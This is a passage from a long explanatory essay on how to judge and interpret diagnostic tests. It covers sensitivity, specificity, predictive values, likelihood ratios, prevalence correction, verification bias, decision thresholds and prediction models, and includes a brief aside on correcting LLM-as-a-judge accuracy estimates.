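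A test with higher sensitivity and higher specificity than another also has a higher PPV and a higher NPV at every prevalence between zero and 100%, so it is the better test wherever it is used. If one test has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, the choice depends on prevalence and on how much harm each kind of error does.

This reasoning also assumes that a test's error rates are the same from one place to another. If the general practice saw mostly advanced disease, its test might have detected 95% of cases only because they were easy to detect. Yerushalmy avoided this problem by taking all four X-rays of every person, which is the safest way to compare tests. When everyone takes both tests, prevalence is the same for both, so a difference in PPV is also meaningful. Sensitivity and specificity matter most when the only evidence comes from separate studies.

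Measures of what a result means, such as the PPV and the likelihood ratio, can also look good when a test misses most cases. Bossuyt gives an invented example of a blood marker for prostate cancer tried on 2,311 men, 118 of whom had the disease. Only three men tested positive, two with cancer and one without. The likelihood ratio is 37, which looks excellent, and the PPV is 67%. But the test missed 116 of the 118 cancers, which is clear from its sensitivity of 2%.

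### Standards set before the study

Someone deciding whether to introduce a test wants to know how many cases it will miss and how many healthy people it will send for treatment or further examination, rather than what one patient's result means. The FDA reviewer raised this kind of objection about the cancers that Galleri had missed.

*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) proposes that researchers set a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity before a study begins, based on what the test will be used for. A test that decides who needs a more burdensome examination might be useful with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30%. It would miss one in 1,000 people with the condition, and 30% of those without it would avoid the further examination. A test that leads directly to risky treatment would usually need a much higher specificity. Researchers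 have to set both minimums because they could reach any sensitivity by moving the cut-off.

One of their examples concerns children with sore throats. About 35% have a bacterial infection that calls for antibiotics, and the rest have viral infections, which antibiotics do not help. Another research team wanted to know whether rules based on symptoms could identify the bacterial cases without a laboratory test. Experts wanted to detect at least 80% to 90% of these cases, and the team settled on a sensitivity of 85%. For every 100 children, this meant treating 30 of the 35 with bacterial infections. The team also wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children, compared with at least 60 in current practice. That left at most 10 prescriptions for the 65 children with viral infections, so the specificity also had to be at least 85%.

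None of the rules passed. One rule exceeded 85% on both sensitivity and specificity, but its confidence intervals extended below that minimum, so the true values might have been too low. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that, for a rule with an expected sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 95%, a study would need about 511 children to show convincingly that both exceeded 85%. Fixing the standard beforehand makes it harder for researchers to declare disappointing results good enough afterwards. Few studies do this. In one review that Korevaar and colleagues cite, only 12% of 126 accuracy studies reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

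The example also shows that planners cannot ignore prevalence. If only 20 of every 100 children had bacterial infections, detecting 85% of them would take 17 prescriptions and leave 23 for the other 80 children, so a specificity of 71% would be enough. Some standards are set as predictive values. Doctors who rule out a blood clot in the lung without a scan commonly require that no more than 3% of patients with a negative result develop a clot over the next three months. Developers can control a test's error rates more easily than the prevalence among its users, which is a good reason to set their targets as error rates, but how strict those targets should be still depends on who will take the test.

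Bossuyt's defence is similarly limited. He recommends sensitivity and specificity for judging the quality of a test, and predictive values, likelihood ratios or similar measures for helping a clinician interpret one result. Critics of sensitivity and specificity think that the clinician's question should come first when evaluating tests too. Bossuyt also denies that the two measures are "intrinsic test characteristics", because they can vary with the setting, the definition of the condition and any earlier testing, so his case for them does not depend on their being constant.

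### Working out prevalence from imperfect tests

Predictive values depend on prevalence, which someone must first estimate. Yerushalmy thought that counting positives might come fairly close, because false positives partly offset false negatives. When the condition is rare, however, false positives far outnumber false negatives. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 10.8% of a population in which 1% have the condition. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive results is a poor estimate of prevalence and gave a correction.

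The share of people who test positive is the denominator of the formula for PPV:

share positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*:

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the test that flagged 10.8%, the estimated prevalence is (0.108 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 1%. The numerator removes the false positives that would appear if nobody had the condition, and the denominator allows for the cases the test misses. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, as with a coin toss, the denominator is zero and the prevalence can't be calculated.

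Predictive values from another study cannot be used to estimate the prevalence. In a study where half of the people had the condition, this test would have a PPV and an NPV of 90%. If we applied those figures to the population above, we would count 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives as cases, and estimate a prevalence of 18.6% instead of 1%. Predictive values measured in the population itself would give the right answer, but measuring them requires finding out the true outcomes there, which would already reveal the prevalence.

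The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% from an earlier study, the estimated prevalence falls to 2.4%. But that specificity came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the prevalence estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

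The same difficulty caused a public controversy early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tested 3,330 residents for antibodies that indicate past infection. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. The test had earlier been negative for 399 of 401 blood samples from people who could not have had the virus, a specificity of 99.5%. At that rate, about 17 of 3,330 uninfected people would test positive, so most of the 50 positives would be real infections.

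Two errors in 401 samples don't establish the specificity that precisely, though. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 98.3% to 99.9%. At the lower end, testing 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 57 false positives on average, more than the survey's 50 positives.

Bendavid and colleagues nevertheless estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected, after weighting their volunteers to resemble its population. That many infections would be 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. They acknowledged that a specificity below 97.9% would cut their central estimate from 2.8% to less than 1%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unweighted results and allowed for the uncertainty in both error rates. Their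 95% interval for prevalence ran from zero to 1.8%.

The survey team then gathered more evidence about the test. The published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), reports the same specificity, 99.5%, with a narrower interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. That corresponds to roughly 10 to 27 false positives, so at least 23 of the 50 positives would be real. The estimated prevalence was 1.2% before weighting and 2.8% after.

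This narrower interval came from combining 14 sets of samples as if the test had the same specificity in all of them. Gelman's blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) lists the results the team had collected. One set had no false positives in 1,102 samples, while another had four in 150. Gelman and Carpenter note that the data do not fit constant error rates. When they let the rates vary between studies but assumed the variation was small, the interval for unweighted prevalence was 0.1% to 2.1%. The survey could not rule out that very few people had been infected, mainly because it was unclear how often the test gave a false positive in that survey.

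AI researchers now use the same correction when one language model grades the answers of another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the grading model as a test and a correct answer as the condition. The formula turns the share of answers the grader accepts (the share of positives) into an estimate of the other model's true accuracy. The grader's sensitivity and specificity come from a smaller set of answers that people have also marked.

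*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the method in a study of reviews of scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. In 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If it classified 10% of a large collection as similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. The correction assumes that the model's error rates were the same throughout the full collection of 65,704 pairs.

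Researchers comparing several models would like to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this works only if the grader has the same error rates whichever model wrote the answers. If the grader more often marks one model's mistakes correct because they are fluent, its specificity is lower for that model, and a correction based on the shared error rates would overstate that model's accuracy.

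## The case for predictive values at the moment of decision

Most people who prefer sensitivity and specificity develop, compare or introduce tests. A doctor who already has a result, however, usually has to act on it before she learns the outcome. Advocates of predictive values argue that at that moment she needs the probability of the outcome given the classification.

### Reasoning from the known to the unknown

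Whether an operation helps or harms a patient depends on whether he has the condition. The doctor doesn't know whether he has it, but she does know his test result, so she needs the probability that he has the condition given that result. Sensitivity instead assumes that he has the condition, which is what she wants to find out, and gives the probability of a result she has already seen. Van Calster and colleagues describe the outcome as "unknown at prediction time" and call PPV and NPV more clinically relevant for that reason.

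Harrell (2017), a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, calls sensitivity and specificity "backwards probabilities" in *Clinicians' Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*. He compares them to a baseball announcer giving the chance that a batter is left-handed after the batter gets a hit. The fans can already see which hand he uses, and they wanted to know his chance of a hit given that hand. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), a guest post on Harrell's website, makes the same complaint about developers who judge hospital prediction models by sensitivity and specificity: "you are conditioning on the wrong thing".

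Few defenders of sensitivity and specificity would dispute this much. The McMaster group accepted that doctors mainly want the predictive values, and Bossuyt recommends such measures for interpreting a single result. The disagreement is about whether studies should report the probability itself or the error rates from which a doctor can calculate it.

Doctors often skip this calculation. Many learned the mnemonic "SnNout", which means that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the condition out. Morgenstern, an emergency physician, shows on his blog First10EM (2021) how this can fail. He imagines 100 patients with headaches, ten of whom have bleeding around the brain, and a decision rule with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. Ten patients get a negative result and one of them has a bleed, so the probability of a bleed after a negative result is 10%, the same as before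 the rule was applied.

Morgenstern is too harsh in suggesting that a real rule for these patients, the Ottawa rule, is not much better, with a sensitivity of about 100% and a specificity between 7.5% and 15%. If the sensitivity is 97%, near the bottom of its confidence interval, and the specificity is 10%, a negative result lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%. The rule's weakness is that fewer than one patient in ten gets a negative result. Trevethan accepts the mnemonic only when sensitivity is extremely high, and warns that low specificity makes it less useful.

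Writers on diagnosis usually trace the term "predictive value" to Vecchio's 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on what a single test result means in unselected populations. He showed that even when a test is accurate, most of its positive results can be false if few of the people tested have the condition. Psychologists had reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier.

### When a valid test adds errors

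In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed psychological tests that clinicians used to classify patients, for example as psychotic or not. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its PPV. They proposed that a test should have to produce more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. Readers could seldom check whether a test did this, because researchers almost never reported the base rates.

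Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gives an example. A test sign identifies 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Psychotic patients missed | Other patients wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sign | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Call nobody psychotic | 100 | 0 | 100 |

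The sign is valid, since psychotic patients are far more likely than other patients to show it. But a clinician who relied on it would make 50 more errors than one who ignored it and always predicted the more common outcome.

The general condition follows from counting errors. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, writes the share of correct classifications as prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity. The share of errors is the remainder:

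errors with the test = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If the condition affects fewer than half of the patients, calling everyone negative gives a share of errors equal to the prevalence. The test does better only if

sensitivity × prevalence > (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The left side is the share of true positives and the right side is the share of false positives. A test for a condition that affects a minority therefore reduces errors only if its PPV is above 50%. Here the PPV is 85/220, or 39%. The sign would reduce errors only if the prevalence were above 15%. If most patients have the condition, the clinician could instead call everyone positive, and the test improves on that only if its NPV is above 50%.

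The same reasoning applies to improvements in a test. In another of Meehl's examples, a revised index detects 20% more of the people with schizophrenia, while its false positive rate rises by only 5%. If both figures are percentage points, then among 1,000 outpatients, 100 of whom have schizophrenia, the revised index finds 20 more cases and wrongly flags 45 more people. The sum of sensitivity and specificity rises, but the index makes 25 more errors overall.

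Meehl and Rosen showed that nobody can tell from sensitivity and specificity alone whether a test improves decisions. The two measures are still useful, since Meehl and Rosen needed them to reach these results. Their count treats all errors as equally bad, but missing a psychotic patient may be much worse than investigating a healthy one. In that case, 150 errors that include 15 missed patients may be better than 100 missed patients. Meehl acknowledged this in a footnote and suggested asking how many errors of one kind the clinician would tolerate to avoid one of the other.

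### From harms and benefits to a threshold

The tolerable ratio of errors leads to a *decision threshold*, the probability of the condition above which acting is better than not acting. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition. If he has it, treatment gives him a benefit *B*, compared with leaving him untreated. If he does not, treatment does him a harm *H*. On average, treating him gains

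*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

This is positive when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *H*/*B*, or equivalently when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

If a needed operation does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold for operating is a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This is the reasoning behind the usual cut-off for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this threshold means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 for each one on a malignant tumour, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two.

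Doctors do not have to assign values to *B* and *H* separately, because only their ratio matters. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking a doctor for the largest number of patients she would send for biopsy to find one cancer. If she says 20, she accepts 19 needless biopsies per cancer found, and her threshold is 5%.

Sensitivity does not appear in the formula. For a test with two results, the doctor should act on a positive result if the PPV is above the threshold, and refrain after a negative result if the remaining risk (one minus the NPV) is below it. In the example from NPS, the exercise ECG had the same sensitivity in the clinic and the community, but its PPV was 86% in the clinic and below 50% in the community. If the threshold for a further procedure were 50%, a positive result would justify it only in the clinic.

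A positive result can also justify the same action on two tests with very different sensitivities. Suppose one test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and another has a sensitivity of 9% and a false positive rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 9 for both, so they have the same PPV at any given prevalence. A patient who tests positive has the same reason to accept treatment whichever test he took. The tests differ in how many people with the condition they miss, which matters to a health service and to anyone who tests negative.

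A cut-off chosen from sensitivity and specificity can conflict with the decision threshold. Some researchers choose the cut-off that maximizes their sum. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this amounts to using the prevalence as the threshold. Flagging one more person with probability *p* is expected to raise sensitivity by *p* divided by the number of people with the condition, and to lower specificity by (1 − *p*) divided by the number without it. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *p* is above the prevalence. For the 894 women in the ADNEX study, that threshold would be 49%, but the clinicians consulted about ADNEX considered 5% to 40% reasonable.

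Van Calster and colleagues also reject fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity", the kind of standard that Korevaar and colleagues recommend. With a 10% cut-off, the ADNEX model found 95% of malignant tumours among the 894 women but only 73% at the Danish general hospitals and practices. A minimum sensitivity of 85% would have required a cut-off near 5% in the Danish group, as if needless treatment did less harm there. This criticism applies less to Korevaar and colleagues' example of sore throats, because the doctors derived the minimums from how many prescriptions they would accept per 100 children.

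### What a cohort shows without Bayes' theorem

Medical students usually learn to calculate a PPV from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Harrell objects that this is unnecessary when the data come from a cohort. *Diagnostic tests 2*, a statistics note in the *British Medical Journal*, uses results from 344 patients who had liver scans. The scan was abnormal in 263 of them, of whom 231 proved to have liver disease, so the PPV can be calculated directly as 231/263, or 88%. Of the 81 patients with normal scans, 54 had no disease, so the NPV is 67% (the note misprints it as 0.59).

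A student who used Bayes' theorem would calculate a sensitivity of 231/258, multiply it by a prevalence of 258/344 and divide by the share of abnormal scans, 263/344. The 258s and the 344s cancel, leaving 231/263.

The detour can do harm when some patients never have the reference standard. Doctors are often reluctant to order a painful or risky procedure for someone with a negative test result. This causes *verification bias*, which Harrell calls workup bias. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and doctors verify the outcome of everyone with a positive result but only a random tenth of those with a negative one:

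| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| **Negative** | 9 | 81 | 810 | 900 |

Among the verified people, the test found 80 of 89 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 90%. But 9 of the 90 verified negatives had the condition, so about 90 of all 900 negatives probably had it. The test therefore found 80 of about 170 cases, a sensitivity of about 47%. Specificity has the opposite error, appearing to be 80% when it is about 98%. The PPV is 80% and the NPV is 90% with or without the correction, because each uses only people with the same test result, and the verified people are representative of everyone with that result.

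A doctor who used Bayes' theorem to combine the uncorrected error rates with the true prevalence of 17% would get a PPV of 48% instead of the correct 80%. Dividing the true positives by their row total, which counts all positive tests, would have given her the right PPV even if she didn't know that the error rates needed correcting.

This protection depends on doctors using only the test result to choose whom to verify. Suppose 100 of the 900 people with negative results have worrying symptoms, and 30 of those 100 have the condition, compared with 60 of the other 800. If doctors verify 90 of the people with symptoms and nobody else, they will find about 27 cases and estimate the NPV at about 70%, although it is 90% for all 900.

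Harrell's remedy is to condition on the result and on whatever else influenced the doctors, such as age and sex. Here that would mean calculating separate probabilities for people with and without symptoms. The 70% is correct for people with symptoms, but no method could calculate the probability for the others, because the study contains no information about them. The remedy works only if doctors verify at least some people in each group.

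Estimating NPV and sensitivity requires an equally good reference standard for positive and negative results, which NHS-Galleri did not have. Cancers that stayed hidden after a negative blood test make both the test's NPV and its sensitivity look too high, but they do not affect its PPV.

### Taking a predictive value elsewhere

The usual objection to using predictive values is that a PPV holds only for the population in which researchers measured it. Morgenstern raises it even though he thinks sensitivity and specificity are useless to clinicians. If a doctor diagnosed blood clots by tossing a coin, with heads as a positive result, the PPV would be 100% in a clinic where every patient had a clot. *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* (1995) warns that published predictive values may differ substantially from those in ordinary practice, where most diseases are less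 common than in studies, and recommends standardising them for prevalence.

The objection is decisive against a PPV published on its own, but much weaker against a PPV published with the study's prevalence. Post-test odds equal pre-test odds times the likelihood ratio, so if the likelihood ratio stays the same:

new post-test odds = study's post-test odds × (new pre-test odds / study's pre-test odds)

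Three-quarters of the liver patients had disease, so the odds of disease were 3 to 1 before the scan. An abnormal scan raised them to 231 to 32, or about 7.2 to 1. In a clinic where a quarter of patients have liver disease, the odds before the scan are 1 to 3, a ninth of the odds in the study. If an abnormal scan multiplies the odds by the same factor there, it raises them to about 0.8 to 1, which is a PPV of 45% instead of 88%. A calculation from sensitivity and specificity makes the same assumption and gives the same answer, so predictive values are just as useful here if researchers also report the study's prevalence.

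Sometimes a doctor does not need the new prevalence. A reader of First10EM pointed out that a doctor whose patients are less likely to have the condition than the study's patients can safely rely on the published NPV, since the NPV for her patients should be higher. Morgenstern replied that she is then already using a pre-test probability and might as well use likelihood ratios. The reader answered that judging a probability to be lower is often easier than estimating it precisely.

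### Choosing which test to order

Several readers of Harrell's post defended sensitivity and specificity. One, named Martin, argued that doctors need them to decide which test to order. He wrote that an ECG cannot rule out a heart attack and a D-dimer blood test cannot confirm a clot in the lung. Harrell replied that none of this required sensitivity or specificity. He wanted to know how much each piece of information changes the odds of disease. He also asked why a test should be treated differently from a patient's sex, since nobody teaches doctors to calculate the probability that a patient is male given that the patient has the disease.

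An example helps to judge who is right. A patient has a 20% chance of a condition, and the doctor can order either of two tests:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test A** | 95% | 60% | 37% | 2% |
| **Test B** | 60% | 95% | 75% | 10% |

If the threshold for treatment is 5%, the doctor would treat the patient after either result of test B, so only test A can change what she does. If the threshold is 50%, she would leave him untreated after either result of test A, so only test B is worth ordering. Martin is right that the tests' error rates give them different uses, but the choice between them depends on the last two columns and the threshold, as Harrell maintains. A cohort of similar patients who took both tests would supply those columns directly.

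Such a cohort often does not exist. Harrell concedes that sensitivity and specificity may have a place "when you don't have data, or at least the needed data", which is a larger exception than he suggests. Clyde Schechter, another reader, observed that doctors use the same test to screen healthy people and to confirm a suspected disease. In his view, the error rates are much the same in both settings because they generally come from the test's physical and chemical properties, and a doctor who knows them can understand why the same result means something so different in each setting. He added that most of the clinicians he deals with are shocked to learn how low the PPV of most screening tests is. Steve Pitts similarly argued that a test's properties are more constant than the probabilities of individual patients. Harrell warned him not to assume that those properties are "quite that constant".

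### Using everything the doctor knows

The *principle of total evidence*, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap formulated in the 1940s, supports the argument from the moment of decision. It holds that a person who applies probabilities to a real situation should condition on everything she knows. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason for following it. Someone who looks at free evidence before deciding can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it, so she can expect to do no worse. If some possible finding would make another action better, she can expect to do better.

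Sensitivity does not meet this requirement, because it conditions on the outcome, which the doctor does not know. The PPV conditions on the test result, which she does know, but it leaves out everything else she knows, such as the patient's age and symptoms. By this principle, the PPV is better than sensitivity, but a probability based on both the result and those other facts is better still.

Doctors often try to include other facts about the patient through the pre-test probability. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, argue that this usually gives the wrong answer. In their example, a doctor sees a patient with a swollen leg and estimates the probability of a deep vein clot with the Wells score, which takes account of swelling, cancer and other facts. She then updates that probability using the sensitivity and specificity of ultrasound from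 published studies. The pre-test probability is specific to patients like this one, but the published sensitivity and specificity are averages over all kinds of patients. Severe clots cause more swelling and may also be easier to see, so the scan's sensitivity is probably higher in patients with very swollen legs.

Suppose such a patient has a 50% chance of a clot before the scan, and that ultrasound has a specificity of 95% and an average sensitivity of 90%. After a negative scan, the average figures imply a 10% chance of a clot. If the sensitivity in patients like her is 98%, the chance is really 2%. A doctor who treats patients when the chance of a clot is above 5% would give her a blood-thinning drug based on the first figure but not the second.

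Weisenthal and Chowdhry write that the usual calculation is correct only if the test result is independent of the patient's other characteristics. This independence must hold separately among people with the disease and among people without it. Swelling and a positive scan are correlated in the whole population because clots cause both, but that correlation alone doesn't make the calculation wrong.

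They see two ways to fix the mismatch. Researchers could publish sensitivity and specificity for particular kinds of patients, or they could estimate the probability of disease directly from the test result and the patient's characteristics, as Harrell recommends. The second approach would require many new studies and risk calculators.

### Whose prevalence applies?

Every patient belongs to many groups, such as men, smokers, people over 60 and residents of one town, and the condition may have a different prevalence in each. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the *reference class problem*. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that a patient may even be right to ignore base rates. He was criticising psychologists who had concluded from experiments that people irrationally neglect them.

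In Cohen's example, a patient's symptoms show that he has either disease A or disease B. The diseases are equally fatal if untreated, and combining the treatments is dangerous. For demographic reasons, A is 19 times as common as B. Researchers have tried a test on equal numbers of people with each disease, and it was correct 80% of the time. The patient's result is B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he has A is 19/23, or 83%, but Cohen thought he should choose the treatment for B. Cohen's view was that an administrator who wants as many correct diagnoses as possible might follow the base rate, but the patient cares only about his own case.

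Counting patients shows why this advice is wrong. Of 100 people with these symptoms, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test reports B for 19 of the people with A and 4 of the people with B. If all 23 take the treatment for B, 19 get the wrong treatment, compared with 4 if they all take the treatment for A. Each of the 23 cares only about his own case, but he knows nothing that distinguishes him from the others, so his chance of having A is 19 in 23. Cohen's 80% is the predictive value in a trial that recruited equal numbers of people with each disease, and it applies to patients for whom A and B are equally likely before the test.

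Cohen's phrase "demographic reasons" points to a real difficulty, however. If A is common only because it spreads in a region that this patient has never visited, the odds of 19 to 1 do not apply to him. That is a reason to find a better base rate for him, and the 80% would be right only if that rate happened to be one half.

To use the total evidence, the doctor would choose the narrowest group that matches everything they know about the patient, but narrow groups contain few people. Suppose that 10% of a large community has narrowed arteries, and that a study included only 20 people who closely resemble the patient, three of whom had the disease. The prevalence in this group is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 38%. A positive exercise ECG multiplies the odds by six, which raises the probability of disease to 40% if the doctor starts from the community figure, but to anything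 from about 17% to 79% if they start from the narrower group's confidence interval.

Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, stresses this interaction between how precise a base rate is and how much the reference class reflects about the person. He also distinguishes between requiring people to adopt a base rate as their own probability and permitting them to, and he allows probability judgements to be indeterminate. A doctor can sometimes decide even when her probability judgement is indeterminate. If her threshold for a further scan is 10%, every figure from 17% to 79% justifies the scan. If her threshold for an invasive procedure is 50%, the range includes figures both above and below it, so she needs another test or better data on patients like this one.

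Reporting sensitivity instead would not avoid the problem, because the doctor would still need a prevalence to interpret the result. She would also have to decide which group of patients' sensitivity to use, as in the case of the patient with the swollen leg.

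## The case for individual probabilities and weighed costs instead of either pair

A PPV leaves out the patient's age, symptoms and part of the test result. A laboratory measures a concentration and ADNEX returns a probability, but a two-by-two table records only whether each person was above or below the cut-off. Some statisticians would therefore replace both pairs of measures. They want each patient to have a probability based on the full result and everything else the doctor knows, and they want studies to show whether acting on such probabilities does more good than harm.

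### What the cut-off hides

Suppose a laboratory measures a blood marker in 400 people, 100 of whom have a certain condition:

| Marker level | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 50 | 6 | 89% |
| **Middle** | 30 | 54 | 36% |
| **Low** | 20 | 240 | 8% |

If the laboratory calls high and middle results positive, the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The PPV is 80/140, or 57%, but this averages two very different groups. Someone with a high result has an 89% chance of having the condition, and someone with a middle result has a 36% chance.

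If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 50%, a doctor who relied on the PPV would treat all 140 people who tested positive, including the 84 with middle results. The laboratory could prevent this by calling only high results positive, but that would lead to mistakes in other decisions. The 344 people who would then test negative have an average risk of 15%. If a harmless scan is worthwhile above 10%, a doctor who saw only the word "negative" would scan all of them, including the 260 with low results, whose risk is 8%.

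A cut-off loses nothing that matters if there is only one decision, everyone has the same threshold for it, and the cut-off is set at that threshold. Harrell, in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, doubts that medicine meets these conditions. A good doctor may hold off on statins for a patient whose cholesterol is just over the limit if he has no other risk factors. Harrell would rather give the doctor a probability of 0.5, which shows that "we don't know much", than a classification that hides the uncertainty.

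### A likelihood ratio for each level

One remedy keeps Bayes' theorem but gives each level of the result its own likelihood ratio. In the example, half of the people with the condition have a high result, compared with 2% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is 25. It is 1.7 for a middle result and 0.25 for a low one. The single likelihood ratio for a positive result is 4, which is much too low for high results and too high for middle ones.

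Doctors can combine these ratios with any pre-test probability. In a general practice where 5% of patients have the condition, a high result raises the probability to 57% and a middle result raises it to 8%. A doctor who knew only that the result was positive would calculate 17% for both.

Doctors can already do this for some tests. Unbound Medicine's *ODDS-LIKELIHOOD RATIOS* gives separate likelihood ratios for ranges of ferritin, a blood protein that reflects the body's iron stores. The Hospitalist's *Measures from Studies of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a patient with a very low level, 8 micrograms per litre. Before the test, the odds of iron-deficiency anaemia were 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio for this level is 55, which raised the odds to about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%.

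Narrower levels lose less information, but each contains fewer people, which makes its likelihood ratio less precise. In the invented example, only six people without the condition had a high result. The formula in *Binary diagnostic tests*, an online statistics tutorial, gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 57 for the likelihood ratio of 25.

A published likelihood ratio for a level is still an average over many patients. *Clinical validity* therefore objects to the claim that likelihood ratios, unlike predictive values, apply to a specific patient. Bossuyt calls using one this way "a leap of faith" unless the doctor understands how age, sex and other illnesses affect the test's errors.

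### One model for all the findings

The other remedy is to estimate the probability of disease from all the findings at once, usually by *logistic regression*. This method adds up the contributions of the findings on the scale of log odds:

log odds of disease = *a* + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × symptom + *b*₃ × test result

Researchers estimate the weights *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ from patients whose outcomes are known. The model can use the test result as a measured value, without a cut-off. ADNEX is a similar model that uses nine findings.

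Moons and Grobbee argue in *Diagnostic studies as multivariable, prediction research* that such models are necessary because doctors never diagnose from a single result. A doctor starts with the patient's history and a physical examination, then decides whether to order a more burdensome or expensive test. She needs to know how much that test would add to what she has already found, and she can't learn this from its sensitivity, specificity or likelihood ratio.

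Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, then is found to have a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a positive scan with a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives a probability of 69%. But if the scan mostly detects the same swelling that causes the symptom, a positive scan might multiply the odds by only 1.5 in patients who already have the symptom, giving a probability of 40%. A regression model fitted to patients with both findings recorded can allow for this overlap. Weisenthal and Chowdhry describe how researchers could evaluate ultrasound for leg clots this way, by comparing the Wells score with an enlarged score that includes the ultrasound result.

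Moons and Grobbee were replying to the clinical epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein. He agreed that sensitivity and specificity served doctors badly, but he thought mathematical models had come to dominate diagnostic research at the expense of doctors' judgement, and he doubted that doctors would use these models. In interviews with about 300 practising doctors, about 95% had said they used none of the methods academics recommended, such as Bayes' theorem and likelihood ratios. They usually judged a test by how often it had been wrong in their own patients.

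Moons and Grobbee answered that this was no reason to abandon the models. They argued that medicine had stopped relying on experience to judge treatments and should do the same for tests. They blamed doctors' resistance on how seldom diagnostic studies reported such models. They also proposed treating a doctor's judgement as one more test, so that researchers could measure what it adds to the other tests.

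Their explanation of the resistance is only partly convincing, because the doctors interviewed had rejected methods that medical schools did teach. One said he used them only in examinations. Choi's *Future challenges for diagnostic research* suggests a more practical answer, putting a complex model behind a simple interface. A doctor could type in a few findings and read off a probability without understanding the model, just as most people drive without knowing how the engine works. Choi also warns that simple calculations can be badly wrong. In one screening study, correcting for verification bias reduced the estimated sensitivity of a stool test for rectal tumours from 91.6% to 27.8%.

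Regression models also need more data than most diagnostic studies collect. Bossuyt cites a survey in which the median study had 119 participants, of whom 49 had the condition. Van Calster and colleagues report that early guidance set a minimum of 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group just to check an existing model.

A model's probabilities can be wrong in a new setting, too. ADNEX's estimates for the 894 women add up to about 353 expected malignant tumours, but there were 434. Researchers call a model *calibrated* if, for example, 20% of the people with an estimate of 20% have the condition. Even then, the estimate may be wrong for some kinds of patients who receive it. Van Calster and colleagues consider it practically impossible for a model to be right for every combination of findings. An "individual" probability therefore still describes a group, though usually a much narrower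 one than everyone who tests positive.

### Evidence, belief and action

As *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) recounts, the statistician Richard Royall separated three questions that people often confuse: whether some data are evidence for a claim, what someone should believe, and how they should act. Each question has a counterpart in diagnosis.

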